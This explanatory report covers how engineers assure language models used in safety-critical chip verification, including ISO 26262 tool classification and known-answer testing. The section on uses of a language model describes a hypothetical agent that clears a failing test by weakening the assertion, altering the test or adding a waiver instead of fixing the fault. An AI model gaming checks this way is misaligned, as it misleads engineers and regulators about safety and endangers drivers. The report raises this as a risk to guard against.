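# Large language models in safety-critical hardware engineering: how their use is assured and where assurance fails

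## How chips are checked before manufacture, and where language models take part

Hardware is safety-critical if a fault in it could injure someone, as with the chip that controls a car's brakes. Engineers describe such a chip in code and check the code for months before a factory makes the chip. They now use large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text and source code to generate more of both, to answer questions about specifications, look for mistakes, write design code and tests, and sometimes operate conventional design tools. LLMs make errors, and a finished circuit can't be patched like software, so a company that uses them needs some reason to believe that an error will be found before a driver depends on the chip. The company can classify the tool by the harm its errors could do, test it on cases with known answers, check its output by independent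 means, and have people approve exceptions.

The use of language models builds on an older process for checking chips, which is easiest to follow on one small circuit. A watchdog timer restarts a processor when its software stalls. Working software sets the timer's counter back to zero at regular intervals. If the software stalls, the count reaches a limit and triggers a reset. If the watchdog in a brake controller fails to reset a stalled processor, the controller no longer responds to the pedal.

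Automotive suppliers rarely publish their designs, but OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, has published the specification and test documents for a watchdog circuit it has already sent to manufacture. The circuit does the same job as an automotive watchdog.

### From specification to sign-off

The specification states in prose what the circuit must do. OpenTitan's *AON Timer Technical Specification* describes a watchdog, a 32-bit counter with two thresholds. The watchdog interrupts the processor as a warning at the "bark" threshold and requests a system reset at the "bite" threshold. Software can lock the settings so that later code cannot switch the watchdog off by accident or malice, and one setting pauses the count while the chip sleeps. Reviewers can find missing or contradictory requirements in a specification. Later checks are poor at this because they mostly compare the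 design with the specification as written.

The watchdog must bite on every clock tick when the count is *at least* the threshold. Suppose the design instead makes it bite only when the count is *equal to* the threshold. We can follow this error through the remaining steps.

Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog, which describes the circuit's behaviour clock cycle by clock cycle. The mistake in the watchdog is one wrong operator on one line, which tests whether the count equals the threshold instead of whether it has reached or passed it. In normal running this makes almost no difference, because a count that climbs by one has to equal the threshold before it can pass it. But suppose the start-up code first allows 20,000 ticks, then shortens the limit to 10,000 before locking the settings, and the count is at 12,000 when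 the change takes effect. If the software hangs at that moment, a correct watchdog triggers on the next tick. The faulty one has to count through the rest of its range, about 4.3 billion ticks, and wrap round to zero before it reaches 10,000. At an assumed 200,000 ticks a second, that takes about six hours.

**Simulation** runs the RTL on chosen inputs. Engineers write a testbench, which is code that supplies the inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation can find faults only in behaviour that the inputs trigger. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the dominant method. Choosing the inputs is the hard part. To avoid simulating billions of ticks, the testbench described in OpenTitan's *AON Timer DV Document* normally starts the counter slightly below the threshold and lets it climb. The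 faulty watchdog passes any such test that only waits for the first reset request. A stricter checker might detect that the request lasts one tick when it should persist. The testbench occasionally starts the counter above the threshold, and one of those runs would expose the fault, provided the checker expects a reset request there.

Engineers also record coverage, meaning which settings and situations the tests have exercised. OpenTitan tracks the threshold values tried, whether any test locked the settings, and whether any test enabled the pause in sleep. None of the coverage points it lists records whether the count began above the threshold, so coverage could reach 100% with the fault still in place. More generally, Zheng and colleagues say that no single coverage metric can establish completeness.

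**Formal proof** starts from an assertion, a formal statement of how the circuit must behave. For the watchdog, the assertion would be that whenever the timer is running and the count is at least the bite threshold, the reset request is high. A formal prover searches mathematically for any reachable situation that breaks the assertion, so it can find rare combinations that simulation seldom hits. It could produce the 12,000-tick case without anyone having thought of it. However, the number of possible states can grow beyond what the prover can handle, and it proves only what somebody wrote down. OpenTitan plans to use formal proof for the watchdog's communication with the rest of the chip and simulation for the counting.

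**Rule checks** examine the code without running it. A lint tool looks for constructions that are legal but often wrong, such as a value stored in too few bits. Another tool looks for clock domain crossings (CDC), where a signal passes between circuits driven by unrelated clocks and can corrupt data if nothing synchronises it. The watchdog has several such crossings. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, its bark interrupt belongs to the main system's clock and its reset request to a separate always-on clock. A new threshold has to cross from one to the other, and without proper synchronisation the watchdog could read a mix of old and new bits. Engineers run a dedicated tool because ordinary simulation is poor at catching these errors (OpenTitan's testbench models the timing of the crossings only approximately). Neither rule check would report the wrong operator, because the code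 is legal and the comparison happens within one clock domain.

A checking tool reports a violation wherever it finds a broken rule, but not every violation is a real fault. Engineers either fix the violation or write a **waiver**, which records their decision to accept it and normally stops the tool from reporting it. In a waiver file by lowRISC, the non-profit company behind OpenTitan, an entry names the rule, the file and a text pattern for the warnings to suppress, and gives the reason "This is dedicated reset infrastructure, and hence permissible." Because the pattern can match many warnings, one mistaken waiver can hide several real faults.

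**Sign-off** is the formal decision that a design has passed its required checks and may proceed to the next stage or to manufacture. At OpenTitan, a technical committee, or people it nominates, reviews the specification and code again, confirms that every planned test is complete, and reviews the waivers. A copy of the rules for the final design stage, kept by the hardware project Open Se Cura, includes the condition "Lint/CDC clean, waivers reviewed". Here "clean" means that the design has no violations except those that someone has waived.

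After the RTL is settled, software translates it into logic gates and engineers lay those out as a physical pattern. Zheng and colleagues list the checks made at this stage, which test whether the gates are equivalent to the RTL, whether signals arrive in time, and whether the layout obeys the factory's rules and matches the circuit. These checks find errors in translation and layout. They would miss a wrong operator in the RTL itself, and tests on the finished chips would then be the last chance to find it before customers do.

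### A failed first chip and a fault on the road

Correcting a fault in silicon usually means a respin, in which the company changes the design and pays the factory to make the chip again. Public figures for the cost are rough. In *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*, Kumar (2026) reported that a vice president at the chip company Marvell spoke of delay costing hundreds of millions of dollars. According to UDN's *晶片設計也交給AI？* (2026), the founder of the start-up Nurol AI put the cost of a respin at tens of millions, in an unstated currency, and several months. Both figures are remarks by executives with an interest in the subject, and the true cost must vary widely with the chip.

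A faulty first chip is expensive, but it need not endanger anyone, because the company can find the fault in the laboratory before the chip goes into a car. A fault that reaches a vehicle has escaped laboratory testing too. Some chips have gone on sale with watchdogs that can fail to reset them. In *Watchdog* (2012), Texas Instruments warns that the watchdog in one family of microcontrollers "may fail to generate a device reset intermittently" with one of two clock sources. The workaround is to use the other source. In *Watchdog Timer Reset*, Microchip advises customers not to rely on the reset while a program is running, and gives code for a substitute that uses another timer. Texas Instruments' advisory *WD* describes a different chip, in which a low signal on one pin during a watchdog reset can disable the watchdog's reset function. The company fixed this in the chip's next revision.

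None of these notices describes an accident, but whoever builds the brake controller has to find them, understand them and design around them. The faults also involve more than the counter, because the watchdog malfunctions with a particular clock source or when software drives a particular pin low. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) makes the same observation about whole products. Even when a block is correct, its coverage complete and its formal properties proven, the product can still fail through interactions that nobody checked.

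How much checking a carmaker must demand depends partly on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The grade sets how rigorously a safety requirement must be treated, with D the strictest. One such requirement might be that a stalled brake controller restarts within a set time, and the watchdog that restarts it takes on that requirement's grade. Hardware for ASIL D applications can still have faults. STMicroelectronics' *SPC574Sx devices errata JTAG_ID = 0x110A_4041* (2025) lists known faults in a microcontroller that the company offers for such applications. ISO 26262 also has rules for the tools that engineers use, and these apply to a language model used as a tool.

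### Four uses of a language model

Simulators, provers and rule checkers are deterministic engines, conventional tools that apply fixed rules to their inputs. A language model can give two different answers to the same question, and it derives neither from a fixed rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models do best at interpreting, searching and coordinating, inside a process where the engines supply the evidence of correctness. In such a process, the damage a model's error can do depends on the model's task.

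Engineers may ask a language model questions about a design. For example, an engineer might ask when a watchdog timer times out, and the model might wrongly reply that it does so when the count equals the threshold. The reply doesn't change the design itself, but an engineer who believes it may write the wrong comparison operator and then write a test based on the same belief. There may be no record that a model was involved, so a company can easily overlook this use when it lists the tools that could affect safety.

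A reviewer model judges work without changing it. It may judge the faulty line correct (a false acceptance), which leaves the watchdog no worse than before unless people check less carefully because the review found no problems. It may also object to a correct line (a false rejection). Usually this wastes a few hours, but it can do more harm if the engineer trusts the objection and changes a correct *at least* to *equal to*.

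A generator model writes or edits the work, so it can introduce faults. If the fault is in the RTL, the simulator and the prover may still catch it. If it is in the tests or assertions, the checks themselves are wrong. Suppose a watchdog should request a reset when its count is at least the threshold, but the model writes an assertion that covers only the case where the two are equal. A faulty watchdog that requests a reset only when they are equal satisfies this assertion, so the prover returns a valid proof of the wrong statement. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three things an assertion needs: valid syntax, the intended meaning, and the right signals at the right clock cycle. A tool will reject bad syntax, but it cannot detect that the engineer meant "at least", or that the model used the bark threshold where the requirement concerns the bite threshold.

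A language model acts as an agent when it receives a goal, runs tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. An agent asked to clear the failed test that starts the count above the threshold could repair the operator, but it could also change the starting count, weaken the assertion or, if a rule checker reported the problem, add a waiver. Any of these can produce a clean report, but only repairing the operator makes the brakes safer. On long jobs, large designs and tool logs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the agent may act on a summary that omits the important line.

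Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, the three companies that dominate chip design software, sell agents of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the model makes a proposal and a deterministic engine checks it. The engine would catch the wrong operator if it had the right assertion to check, so it matters who wrote the assertion and whether the agent could edit it.

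### How common this is

The most recent large survey is the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which Siemens EDA carried out with Wilson Research Group. Of its 604 participants, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuitry (IC/ASIC in the study's terms) and 284 on FPGAs, which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of IC/ASIC respondents reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. If all 320 respondents answered the question, 5% is 16 projects. The random sampling error is about two and a half percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

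The longer trend is harder to interpret. Siemens EDA gave the historical rate as about 30% and the 2022 rate as 24%. However, *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (Siemens EDA, 2026) explains that the survey recruited from industry lists, including members of the company's own training site, until 2022, and has used an outside sample provider since 2024. Some of the fall between 2022 and 2024 may therefore come from a change in who answered. The 2024 and 2026 results are easier to compare because the recruitment method was the same, although an unusual number of respondents left some questions blank in 2024.

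Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of its 604 participants used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, and that 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The leading applications were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. The survey defined "AI/ML" broadly enough to include older machine learning and optimisation methods. A program that tunes which tests to run counts alongside an agent that writes RTL, so 82.8% can't be taken as the share of teams using language models. Siemens EDA also sells verification tools, and both high adoption and a worrying failure rate suit its business. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but an independent survey would be welcome.

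The study does not attribute the decline to AI, and Siemens EDA states that it does not establish any single factor as the cause. The company points to several changes happening together: more processors and software on each chip, more safety and security requirements, and more interaction between parts. The survey could hardly have tested whether AI contributed, because it first collected adoption figures in 2026 and has no earlier level to compare with. Its participants also came disproportionately from projects on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are very different from brake controllers. A finding from the 2024 edition may be more relevant to cars. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes the decline as especially pronounced among companies, including carmakers, that used to buy chips and now design their own.

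The 5% measures only how often a first chip was good enough to go into production. A project that needed a second version had found at least one fault before production, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many faults reach vehicles. The study's closest evidence on that question is for FPGAs, where Siemens EDA reports that more bugs are reaching production.

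## What safety standards require of a tool that can be wrong

A compiler can mistranslate a correct program, and a lint tool can miss code it is meant to flag. ISO 26262 covers such errors in Part 8, clause 11, "Confidence in the use of software tools". The clause is older than the use of language models in engineering and has no special rules for them, so a supplier that wants to use a model to review its requirements follows the same procedure as one that wants to use a new compiler.

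A car can get type approval without complying with ISO 26262. But most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers require compliance, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association. German law also makes carmakers pay for damage unless they can prove that they developed the product to the state of the art.

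### Impact, detection and confidence

The supplier first records how it intends to use the tool. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists what the record must contain, including the tool's configuration, its task, the computing environment and the highest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) involved. For a language model, the configuration would have to include the model version, the prompt and the documents the model can search.

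**Tool impact (TI)** rates whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. The rating is TI1 if the supplier can argue that the tool could do neither, and TI2 otherwise. Most chip design tools are TI2, and Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* gives simulators, synthesisers and placement tools as examples.

**Tool error detection (TD)** is the supplier's confidence that something will prevent the tool's malfunction or detect its wrong output. High confidence is TD1, medium is TD2, and anything else is TD3. TD concerns how well the tool and everything around it catch the tool's own errors, not how well the tool finds errors in a design. A review tool that misses half the faults in a design can still get TD1 if other people and checks reliably find the faults it misses.

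The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1 the supplier may use the tool without further evidence. At TCL2 and TCL3 the supplier must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is fit for the task.

Specialists describe these levels in opposite ways. Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara describes it as low. According to an article in Semiconductor Engineering, a supplier with good measures for catching a tool's errors needs little confidence in the tool itself, so TCL1 is the lowest level of required confidence. A buyer therefore can't judge from a TCL1 rating whether a reviewer model is any good. Siemens adds that a tool cannot "achieve" a TCL, because the level describes a use of the tool within a particular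 process.

In ZVEI's worked examples, a tool's rating depends heavily on that process. A program that generates C code from a model is rated TI2 because it could translate the model wrongly. If nobody systematically tests the code, the generator is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. If the supplier fully verifies the code with tests, reviews and static analysis, the generator is rated TD1 and therefore TCL1. It also gets TD1 if the supplier compares its code with code produced independently by a second generator, since the two generators are unlikely to fail in the same way.

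ZVEI's example of a static analyser is closer to a reviewer model. The analyser searches code for a specified class of error, such as reading past the end of an array, and the malfunction ZVEI considers is missing such an error. ZVEI rates this TD3, and so TCL3, because the other tests do not focus on that class of error.

One language model can therefore have several ratings in the same company. Consider the watchdog again:

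- **The model drafts invitations to design reviews.** A malfunction cannot affect the circuit, so this is TI1 and TCL1.
- **The model writes the watchdog's RTL.** If engineers write the tests and assertions from the specification without relying on the model, the case resembles ZVEI's fully verified code generator, and TD1 is defensible.
- **The model writes the assertions.** A prover will accept an assertion that states the wrong thing, so the main defence is an engineer who compares it with the specification. TD2 is probably the most the company could claim, which gives TCL2.
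- **The model searches the specification for missing requirements, and nobody else does.** It is now in the position of ZVEI's analyser, at TD3 and TCL3.

These ratings are illustrative, and an assessor might dispute any of them. An engineer's informal question about when the watchdog timer triggers a reset would also be rated TI2, because a wrong answer can end up in the code.

### How a supplier qualifies a tool

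A supplier that cannot justify TCL1 can add checks until the detection rating improves, or it can qualify the tool. Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, an article for the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes four methods:

1. **Increased confidence from use.** The supplier shows that the tool has already served the same purpose in comparable conditions.
2. **Evaluation of the tool development process.** The supplier assesses how the vendor built the tool, against a recognised standard.
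3. **Validation of the tool.** Tests show that the relevant errors either do not occur or will be detected.
4. **Development in accordance with a safety standard.** The vendor built the tool under a standard such as ISO 26262 itself.

Which of them the standard prefers depends on the ASIL. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, listed the first edition's ratings for TCL3. Bagnara reports the same ratings for ASIL C and D from the 2018 edition.

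| Method at TCL3 | ASIL A and B | ASIL C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

For a brake controller at ASIL D, the standard therefore recommends testing the tool directly over relying on a good track record. The same four methods apply at TCL2, and the preferred ones again depend on the ASIL, according to a second article in Semiconductor Engineering. Siemens notes that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends developing TCL2 tools to a safety standard.

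Three of the four methods fit a general-purpose language model badly. Vendors replace their models often, so experience with one version may not carry over to the next. A company that rents access to a model can seldom inspect how the vendor trained it, and the training is unlikely to have followed a functional safety standard. (According to TÜV SÜD, no safety standard fully fits the development of tools anyway, so a vendor may select the relevant requirements from one.)

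The remaining option is validation, which Bagnara explains must take place in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration the user will run in production. He estimates that this takes thousands of tests for a tool that checks C code against the MISRA coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. Those tests derive from written rules or a language definition. No such definition exists for a task like "Find anything wrong with these requirements", so a test set for a reviewer model is much harder to design.

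### NVIDIA's reviewer for DriveOS requirements

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), NVIDIA's own presentation, classifies a model that reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for computers in vehicles. The presentation gives only an expected TCL. A chip team would use such a tool on RTL and hardware specifications instead, but would also classify it under clause 11.

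The company's reason for building it is the volume of work. Engineers have to check requirements against each other and against related documents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Five thousand items make about 12.5 million pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Di Miscio and Saracino cite thousands of items and tens of millions of pairs. They estimate that manual review alone would take tens of thousands of engineering days, and conclude that the company cannot comply without automation.

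The tool grades the requirements on decomposition, correctness, completeness and consistency, and leaves the decision to a person. Di Miscio and Saracino divide its operation into eight phases to look for errors in each. In phases 1 to 3, conventional software starts the service, validates the request and fetches the requirements from a knowledge base. Phases 4 and 5, which they call hybrid, prepare the text for searching and combine the inputs. In phase 6, the language model does its analysis in several stages. In phases 7 and 8, conventional software stores the results and enters them in a database.

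They then list four risks. The table uses "false rejection" and "false acceptance" for what they call false positives and false negatives.

| Risk | Phase | Possible consequence | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input from the knowledge base | 3 | Wrong findings or unintelligible text | The user and the input tool prevent it, and the reviewer tool detects it |
| R2: malformed output in the results database | 8 | Flipped verdicts, an aborted review | The user and the interface prevent it, and the database tool detects it |
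| R3: false rejection | 6 | An engineer misinterprets the finding, with rework and a possible effect on safety | Mitigation in the tool, workflow guardrails, later activities |
| R4: false acceptance | 6 | A faulty requirement goes unnoticed until late, with rework and an effect on safety | Mitigation in the tool, workflow guardrails, later activities |

R1 and R2 are ordinary software problems with ordinary solutions, such as refusing a file that lacks a required field. R3 and R4 come from the model, and their defences are much more general. The list has no separate entry for phases 4 and 5, although they affect the model's input. If they leave out one of two contradictory requirements, no model can detect the contradiction. Di Miscio and Saracino call for a detailed error analysis of each phase, so the company's full analysis may cover phases 4 and 5.

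They tune the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss faults. They rate it TI2 because it can influence safety-related requirements or mask errors in them, and TD1 because of the combined defences, so they expect TCL1. They also forbid using the tool as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. Its findings may only support an argument that rests on human review.

### Testing the argument for TCL1

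The case for TCL1 depends on three premises:

1. The tool cannot edit the requirements, so its errors can reach the product only through people.
2. The company can foresee the kinds of error the tool will make.
3. People or later checks will prevent or detect those errors, with a high degree of confidence.

Access permissions can prevent the tool from editing, which removes the most direct way for a model to do harm. They don't prevent missed faults, so NVIDIA still rates the tool TI2. They also don't prevent R3, where a person acts on the model's mistaken advice about a requirement.

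**Its errors are foreseeable.** The broad categories are, since a reviewer can do little wrong except reject something correct or accept something faulty. But ZVEI's analyser misses one named class of error, so an engineer can ask which other test looks for that class. "False acceptance" covers every possible fault in a requirement, and different faults need different defences. If the specification gives the wrong number for the watchdog's bite threshold, somebody may notice in the laboratory that the reset comes too late. If it omits what should happen when software lowers the threshold below the current count, neither the designers nor the testers have a requirement to work from. To claim TD1, a company would have to list the kinds of fault and name what catches each. Even then, the faults a language model misses are difficult to list, because it may notice a contradiction in one document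 and miss the same contradiction in the next.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that later checks will catch the errors the model misses, and whether they will depends on what the model reviews. If it overlooks the wrong operator in the watchdog's RTL, simulation and formal proof still follow, and both are designed to find that kind of fault. If it overlooks a faulty requirement, the later checks are much weaker, since most of them rely on the specification being correct. The defence that NVIDIA calls "downstream activities" would therefore be stronger for a tool that reviews RTL than for the one NVIDIA has built.

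The remaining safeguard is human review, and its effectiveness depends on whether engineers rely on the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of requirements contains 100 faults. Engineers working alone would find 70 of them, and the model would find 80.

If the engineers still review everything as carefully as before, and are as good at finding the faults the model missed as any others, they find 14 of those 20 and 6 remain. They would probably do worse in practice, because a fault that is hard for a model to find may also be hard for a person. If they found only 8 of the 20, 12 would remain.

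If the engineers instead read only what the model has flagged, all 20 faults remain. That is still fewer than the 30 left by human review alone, but the human review now catches none of the faults the model missed, where before it caught 14 of the 20. In terms of clause 11, the tool has moved towards TD3. A manager who looks only at the number of faults found would see a success and have no reason to suspect that the tool's classification was out of date.

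None of the definitions above attaches a number to "high", so they don't specify what share of the misses people must catch for TD1. Siemens calls TD subjective and thinks it is difficult for a tool vendor to claim TD1 without enough supporting evidence. Catching fourteen out of twenty misses would be a weak basis for the claim. NVIDIA's classification cites kinds of defence but gives no rate of missed faults, either for the model or for the people who check it. TD1 may be justified, but the presentation does not establish it.

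The first Semiconductor Engineering article questions easy TD1 claims in chip design too. Some vendors reach TCL1 by certifying a chain of their own tools in which one checks another, which the article calls weak and risky. Siemens considers certified chains acceptable, but warns that the slightest difference between the certified chain and the customer's voids the certification. The same caution applies to a vendor that sells an AI agent together with the engine that checks it. These critics have commercial interests. The article directs readers to OneSpin, which offered material for qualifying tools, Siemens sells tools that it has qualified by validation, and Bagnara is chief technology officer of a company that makes a code checker. Their reasoning does not depend on those interests, though, and it agrees with ZVEI's examples.

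### When the model only adds to a human review

One reply to much of this is in NVIDIA's presentation, which proposes to argue that human review, *augmented* by the tool, validates the requirements. If engineers still review every requirement as they did before, they catch every fault the old process would have caught, even when the model misses it. In the example, the tool reduces the remaining faults from 30 to 6, and a model that found nothing would leave the number at 30. The objection about missed faults then no longer holds, though false rejections can still mislead people.

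The reply holds only while human review stays as it was. A manager may see that the model finds most of the faults and cut the hours for review. Engineers may keep their hours but skim the passages the model didn't flag, which no record would show. Or the company may drop another check because the model looks for the same faults. Bagnara makes the equivalent point about a conventional code checker, which needs stronger qualification if a company uses it to justify skipping tests. ZVEI likewise warns that a change in the process, such as removing a redundant tool, can invalidate the argument for a TCL. A company that relies on this reply should therefore treat a cut in human review as a reason to reclassify the tool.

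The reply is also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's reason for building the tool. If people cannot compare tens of millions of pairs, then most pairs get no full human review for the tool to add to. Even if the company's estimate of manual effort covers every pair, it works out to roughly a thousand pairs per engineer per day, or one every half-minute. The project loses nothing by letting a model make comparisons that nobody made before, but a problem arises if the company claims in its safety case that all the requirements are consistent with one another. For the pairs that only the model compared, the sole evidence would be that the model found no inconsistency, and NVIDIA's own rule forbids relying on the model alone. The company could instead limit its claim to what people reviewed and present the model's other findings as supplementary.

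Di Miscio and Saracino describe a further change planned at NVIDIA, in which reviewer models would check generator models' output for errors and people would supervise both. The reviewer would then be one of the measures that justify the generator's TD rating. It would also be reviewing text written by another model, whose mistakes may differ from those of the people whose work it reviewed before. The TCL1 argument for reviewing human-written text would therefore not cover this new use.

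*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a chain of tools for automotive software that would depend much less on people. AI designs the architecture, writes the code and test cases, and carries out reviews. The company classifies every AI tool in the chain and validates the output with conventional means such as static analysis and code coverage, leaving minimal human intervention. Over a decade earlier, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues had analysed conventional tools similarly in their paper *ISO 26262*, by modelling a whole chain with its potential errors and the countermeasures against them.

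Slotosch describes the AI proposal as primarily theoretical and without practical experience. The proposal's use of deterministic engines is an advantage, because a static analyser applies its checks consistently and independently of the model, but these engines are limited in what they can detect. Code coverage shows that tests ran a line, and a test can run a wrong line without failing. If AI tools write both the code and the tests, and both misread *at least* as *equal to*, the tests pass and coverage can reach 100%. ZVEI's code generator was rated TD1 on the basis of full verification, which would be hard to claim for an AI generator unless the expected results came from a source that did not share the misreading.

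### Aviation and general industry

Aviation regulators also let companies check a tool's output instead of the tool itself. Under DO-254, the guidance for electronic hardware in aircraft, a company need not qualify a tool if it independently assesses the tool's output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied the same principle to AI tools in a September paper for civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Tools might not need qualification if their users verify the outputs "fully and independently". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

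This principle is easier to apply to a generator than to a reviewer. A generator produces RTL or a test, which other people can examine. A reviewer's most important output is often "no fault found", and the only way to verify that fully is to search for faults again. Independent assessment of a reviewer model therefore requires the full human review discussed above, so the model saves no human effort, although it may find extra faults. A company that wants to save effort has to rely on the model to some degree, and EASA's condition then no longer holds.

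DO-178C, the aviation guidance for software, refers companies that have to qualify a tool to a separate document, DO-330. As Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains, DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For the most critical software, a tool whose output becomes part of the product needs TQL-1, and a checking tool that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. The checking tool needs TQL-4 instead if the company uses its result to justify reducing or dropping another check. Aviation therefore has an explicit rule for the case where NVIDIA's reply no longer holds, whereas under ISO 26262 the supplier has to notice for itself that the TD rating has changed.

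IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the running program. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can miss a fault but cannot put one into the program. A T3 tool produces output that contributes to the program. A reviewer model would normally be T2 and a model that writes code T3. ISO 26262 puts both at TI2 and separates them, if at all, by how well the process catches their errors. Under IEC 61508, an agent that switches from reviewing code to editing it would move from T2 to T3. According to a comment below Iskande's article, people working on the third edition of IEC 61508 aim to describe more explicitly the option of validating a tool's output.

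### Standards still in preparation

Several standards bodies are writing rules for AI and safety, but much of that work concerns AI that runs inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians from a car. The makers of such a network have to worry about training data and unfamiliar streets. A language model that reviews the watchdog's specification is used only during development, and its users need to know what catches its mistakes before the chip is manufactured.

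ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI systems used to design and develop safety functions. Its stated purpose, however, is to help developers apply AI as part of safety functions, and as a technical report it provides information rather than requirements that a company could claim to meet.

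Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 is described as guidance in the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, and Part 3 will give examples. According to a BSI notice, the scope again includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The latest dated step for any part came on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3. *AI-based Tooling*, a set of June 2026 workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the standard as a draft with an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix is the most relevant piece for engineering tools, but suppliers can't yet cite it as a published rule, and its wording could change.

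The aviation standard ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States) addresses AI inside the product. Its title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

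EASA's concept paper on AI (EASA, 2026) is also a draft, released in June as "Proposed Issue 03" and open for comment until 12 August. It extends earlier guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent, so it too concerns AI in aviation products and services. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that, under the earlier issues, a company must qualify the environment in which it trains a model if it claims certification credit for that environment. That rule is about tools that make an AI product, and would not apply to a language model that reviews an ordinary circuit. EASA has separate work on the wider question of AI tools, which Waller lists in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* as "Trustworthy AI tools".

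## Testing a model on cases with known answers

A supplier that has to qualify a language model must rely mainly on validation, which means testing the model. For a model that reviews RTL, the obvious choice is a known-answer test, in which the supplier gives the model modules whose correct verdicts are already known and counts how often it gets them wrong. The supplier decides beforehand what result would be good enough, then tests the model on cases that resemble its engineers' work, in the same configuration they will use.

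A public benchmark also has known answers, but its makers chose the task and the cases to compare models with each other, and anyone can read them, including companies that train models. In a demonstration, the vendor picks the examples, so the audience doesn't learn how many others failed. A trial on live work uses realistic cases but has no answer key. Suppose engineers use a reviewer model for three months and it finds 40 real faults. They can count its false warnings but not the faults it missed. If five more faults turn up later in the laboratory, the engineers know only that the model missed at least five.

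### Designing the test

The supplier first has to state the intended use narrowly enough that test cases can have known answers. "Decide whether this module behaves as its specification requires" is narrow enough, at least for a circuit as small as the watchdog, but "Find anything wrong with this design" is too broad.

The company then collects both faulty and correct modules. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used 114 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty module for the same specification, and showed the model one module at a time. Without pairing, a model can score well for the wrong reason. For example, if the faulty modules came from early drafts and the correct ones from released chips, a model could do well just by telling unfinished code from finished code.

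Other clues are more obvious, such as file names and revealing comments, which Mahmud removed. Mahmud also dropped eight candidates from one source because the specification or the code gave the answer away. A company's own files may contain many such clues, such as comments that cite bug report numbers.

Next, the supplier freezes everything that could affect the answers: the model version, the prompt, the documents and tools available to the model, and settings such as the maximum length of a reply. Even the length limit can affect results. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) ran seven models on 60 design tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, and on some tasks three of the models used up the limit without producing usable code. When Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384, one model went from 28 tasks solved to 43 and from fifth place to first. The limit may not explain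 the whole increase, because Bhadra had also improved the program that reads the replies, and the providers could have changed their models between the two runs.

The supplier should also set its acceptance limits before the run, for instance no faulty modules missed and at most one in ten correct modules rejected. If the model declines to judge a faulty watchdog, the supplier should count a miss unless an engineer then reviews it. A strict test would also count a miss if the model rejects the faulty watchdog for an imaginary error in its reset logic, because an engineer who finds that logic sound may then pass the module. In *LintLLM*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a rule of this kind and credited a tool with finding a planted defect only if it reported the right line.

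### Checking the answer key

The oracle is the procedure or person that establishes the correct verdict. If a module violates its specification in even one simulation run, it is faulty. Showing that a module is correct is much harder, and often the only evidence is that it passes its tests.

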